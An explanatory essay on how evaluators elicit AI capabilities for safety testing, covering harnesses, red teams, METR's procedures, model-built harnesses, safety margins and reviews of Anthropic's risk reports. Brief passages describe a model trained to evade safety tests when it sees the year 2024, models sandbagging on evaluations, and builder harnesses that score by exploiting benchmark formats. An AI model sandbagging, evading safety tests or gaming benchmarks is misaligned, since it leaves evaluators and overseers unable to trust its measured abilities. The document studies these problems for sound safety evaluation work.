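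Unlike a tank, an AI model can also help design the system for using it, its harness. GPT-5 wrote the code that divided up the documents it was reading, and other models have revised harnesses for one another. In an army, better equipment and better ideas about using it come from different people and often arrive decades apart. A single new AI model can provide both, which could shorten the delay still further.

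The last difference is that Biddle argues better weapons make skill more important, while coding results suggest better models make the choice of harness less important. One likely reason is that a model is both the weapon and the soldier, so training on long tasks builds some doctrine into each new version, whereas a better tank does not come with a better crew.

The evidence is mixed, though, on whether aids lose value as models improve, since keeping the reasoning still raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score a great deal. Aids that make up for a weakness probably do lose value, but a longer memory or a larger team may gain value because a stronger model can do more with it. Only aids that gain value as models improve behave like skill in Biddle's theory.

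## How can evaluators test for abilities that depend on use?

An evaluator who wants to know what people could do with a model has to try the methods those people might use, and allow for harnesses that nobody has written yet. No set of tests covers everything, but evaluators can search more widely, record how much effort they put into the search, and leave a margin for abilities they missed.

### Searching beyond one setup

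One way evaluators can widen a test is to use a *red team*, a group that tries to misuse a system so that the developer can see what is possible.

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several harnesses | Abilities that depend on memory or on how the work is divided | Engineering time | Anything that needs a harness nobody tried |
| Several token budgets | Tasks that a limit cut short | Computing | Failures that more computing doesn't fix |
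| Fine-tuning for the task | Abilities that prompts don't bring out | Training data and access to the model | Strategies missing from the training data |
| A real user's tools | Abilities that a bare model lacks | Safe copies of those tools | Tools the testers didn't think of |
| Whole tasks as well as parts | Skills that help or hinder one another | Long runs and expert marking | Most combinations, since there are too many to test |
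| Expert red teams | Approaches that only a specialist would think of | Scarce people | What a larger or more skilled group would find |
| Harnesses written by a model | Many designs in a short time | Computing and practice tasks | Tasks that have no practice examples |

Testing these factors one at a time misses interactions between them, such as the one between reasoning effort and harness for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But testing every combination is expensive. Three harnesses, three budgets, two sets of tools and two versions of the model make 36 setups. Running each setup five times on 100 tasks, at $10 a run, costs $180,000. A cheaper plan is to run all 36 once on 20 practice tasks, for $7,200, and the best three five times each on 100 new tasks, for $15,000.

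The new tasks are essential because a setup can do well on the practice tasks by luck. If all 36 setups had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score on the practice tasks would still be about 74%, but the setup that got it would score only about 50% on the new tasks.

Results from fine-tuning are harder to interpret, since training can add an ability as well as reveal one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of training a model to evade safety tests by reacting to the year 2024 in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success after such training is poor evidence that the model had the ability before. Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model, because a model that learns to copy human demonstrations may do worse than it would with its own methods. Those methods can differ from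 people's. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

Whether evaluators should count an ability that appears only after fine-tuning depends on who will use the model. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, but most users of a chat service can't.

### Deciding which failures count

In 2024, METR proposed a procedure for evaluators who can't do all this work themselves. The evaluators start with a model that already follows instructions, and give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long histories. They use practice tasks to improve the setup, then run the test and read the failures, which METR sorted into three kinds.

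A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. A *real* failure, such as a mistake about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A *tradeoff* has a fix that would help on this task but hurt performance on others. Having an agent check every step, for example, reduces mistakes but may make it run out of tokens.

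Evaluators repair spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes. They try to fix real failures only on the practice tasks, and leave any that occur in the final test. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and its 60 failures consist of 15 spurious ones, 10 tradeoffs and 35 real ones. Its adjusted score is 55%, or 65% if the evaluators count the tradeoffs as successes too. Both figures may be too high, because a model that gets past a refusal can still fail the rest of the task, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate a model's abilities than to underestimate them.

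Under this procedure, evaluators may stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure on the practice tasks, even if new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

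METR measured how much elicitation could improve performance, using 195 fairly easy tasks such as repairing a faulty server. In a simple harness, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

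METR tentatively concluded that evaluators need to test a model after post-training, and that it isn't easy to get dramatically more out of a post-trained model. The first conclusion has held up well. The second fits the small differences between today's good coding harnesses, but nobody could have used that 8-point gain to predict the gap of 36 to 80 points between two harnesses for Astra. METR had warned that its estimate might be too low, partly because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's own service.

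The UK AI Security Institute has turned similar advice into a checklist for its teams. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They then look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The institute admits that part of elicitation is a craft, and treats the checklist items on that part as evolving norms.

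The institute also relates its experiments to particular kinds of attacker, because a single figure for all attackers would be too high for a novice with a chat subscription or too low for a state-backed group. It hopes to use elicitation for forecasting as well, since abilities that take experts weeks to elicit today may be ordinary features of later models.

### Letting a model build the harness

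Skilled engineers are scarce, so evaluators may have models do some of the search. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well this works on four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. A *builder* model received 195 sample questions with answers and wrote a harness for a weaker model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then ran the harness on a hidden test of 3,900 questions.

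| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, alone | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses it wrote for itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 runs with a harness | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best single run | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in UserHarness, which people designed | 93.9% |

The model scored higher with each of the 57 harnesses than it did alone, and with many of them it also beat the stronger GPT-5.4. Scores depended heavily on the builder's ability and reasoning effort. Harnesses by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% at low effort and 85.6% at the highest. How often a builder tried its harness on the practice questions made little difference. Results also varied by chance, and in one case three attempts by the same builder differed by 20 points. An evaluator using this method should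 therefore have a strong builder write several harnesses and choose one by its score on the practice questions.

However, some of these scores don't show what GPT-5.4-mini can do. One of Opus 4.7's harnesses answered nearly every question with ordinary code and fixed rules, and scored 87.9%. On the benchmark BigToM, most questions depend on whether a character saw something change, and GPT-5.5 wrote rules that got all of them right. Qian and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because finding such patterns is part of a builder's skill. That is fair if the aim is to measure the builder. An evaluator who wants to measure the weaker model should also run the harness without it, or replace it with an even weaker one, and see how far the score drops.

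Several of the best harnesses together corrected 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors. This doesn't show that the model had nearly all the necessary abilities, because guessing could produce a similar result on two of the four benchmarks. Those two offer only two answers per question, and five random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time.

The researchers also had five builders write harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. Its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but it did worse than it had alone in 9 of the 20 pairings of builder and benchmark. A search over harnesses should therefore always include the plainest one.

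So far, models seem much less useful for deciding what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations but that its staff found none of them useful.

### How large a margin?

Any search for these abilities will miss some, so a developer can leave a *safety margin* by acting before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. To choose the size of this margin, the developer needs a way to express how much future improvements might add to the model's abilities.

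*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a measure called the *compute-equivalent gain*. Evaluators add an improvement, such as a tool, to a model trained with compute C and measure its new score. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

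Their examples include Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so

C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

The fine-tuning had used about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. On other questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its computing, but on translation it showed no significant gain even though it had a translation tool. The gain ranged from 1, meaning none, to more than 20, depending on the task. The upper figure may be too high, because the definition assumes that the larger model was trained efficiently, and by later standards GPT-3 was not.

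Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least some tasks. A developer could use such a number to decide which models need protections. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at the level a plain model would reach with 100 units of training compute. If the developer expects improvements worth a factor of 5 before its next test, it should have protections in place for any model trained with 20 units or more. If somebody then finds an improvement worth a factor of 20, a model trained with 5 units can reach the dangerous level, and models trained with between 5 and 20 units are unprotected.

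A developer shouldn't simply reuse these factors in 2026, because they describe what tools and prompts added to models that mostly came without them, whereas current models learn to reason and use tools during training. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. The measure is also undefined when a plain model can't do the task at all, which is true of much agent work. It also isn't clear how gains combine. Two improvements with factors of 5 may have a combined factor of 25, or barely more than 5.

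A margin based on recent experience with similar tasks would be more useful than one factor for all abilities. A single factor would be needlessly large for most coding tasks and far too small for the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where outside groups eventually got GPT-5.6 Sol to score 82 points higher than it had with the official harness.

### When a failed search supports a claim of safety

Redwood Research says that if a developer wants to argue that a model is safe because a red team couldn't make it do harm, the red team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for, those the developer is worried about. A hundred full-time specialists could reasonably stand in for terrorists who work alone. They couldn't match the whole community that experiments with open models, but they can read whatever it publishes, and so can keep up with the lone attackers who read it too.

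The number of attempts matters as well as the skill of the people making them. If 30 independent attempts by a red team all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be close to 10%. Even if it were only 0.5%, a thousand users who each tried once would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

The argument also holds only for a limited time, because a better harness can appear the day after the test. The developer has to repeat the test as methods improve and leave enough margin to cover improvements between tests. This approach works only while the developer can still restrict the model if a new result is worrying, which it can't do once the weights are public.

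A test can also miss an ability because the model *sandbags*, or deliberately does worse than it could. Training the model to do its best should help, but it may not remove the sandbagging that matters. For example, a developer with ten dangerous tasks might train the model on five and test it on the other five, but the model might sandbag on only one task, which is among those it wasn't trained on.

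METR's work shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment drew on past trends, a little information from Anthropic, and flaws METR noticed in the runs, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

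By September, METR's own tests had become a smaller part of its evidence. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests itself. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists public information about how AI performs in real use and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

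Evidence from real use can reveal abilities that no test was designed to find. But much of it comes from the company whose model is under review, and outsiders can't reproduce it. Giving outsiders better access helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

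Elicitation also matters to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In discussing misalignment, the risk that models act against human intentions, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting unnoticed. The reliability of that claim depends on the effort made to find such capabilities, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can judge the company's reasoning, but they can't check whether a better harness would have revealed more.

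METR's reviews of a different risk, that of AI automating research and development, show why a margin is useful. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold serves as a safety margin, so METR could doubt that any margin was left without believing that disaster was close.

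Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of testing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, asks companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation on models that could pose systemic risks. They should try at least as hard as the relevant attackers realistically could, using a harness and tools similar to those expected in actual use. They also have to update their reports when further training, new tools or more computing materially change what a model can do. The Code's standard is close to Redwood Research's. It lets companies adopt better methods, but outsiders may find it hard to check whether they tried hard enough.

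### Is the search worth it?

Evaluators can't try every possible harness, but they need to cover only what the users of concern could find and afford. They can stop once they have clearly tried harder than those users could. This is realistic when the concern is a fraudster with a small budget, but usually not when it is a state or thousands of people sharing their discoveries. In those cases, evaluators should say that they have found no upper limit, as METR did with Mythos 5.

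Strong harnesses can also be overfitted to one benchmark. Keeping the test questions separate prevents a builder from memorizing answers, and in Qian and colleagues' study, practice scores were only about 2 points higher than test scores on average. But the practice and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so rules that exploit a benchmark's format worked equally well on both. Only tasks from another source would show whether a harness is useful more widely. In a safety test, an overfitted harness mostly causes false alarms, but it is a bigger problem for a customer who buys a model because of the resulting score.

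It is still difficult to compare models that evaluators have tested in different ways, and using the same harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment. METR developed most of its 2024 techniques on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the gap it measured between the two may have come from unequal effort. Evaluators can publish one score from a fixed, simple setup and another from the best setup they found, much as ARC Prize now does. They can add a capability curve for each if their budget allows. Next to the second score, they should state how many setups they tried and how much time and money they spent, because a score of 60% after an afternoon's work is more likely to understate a model's ability than the same score after three months.
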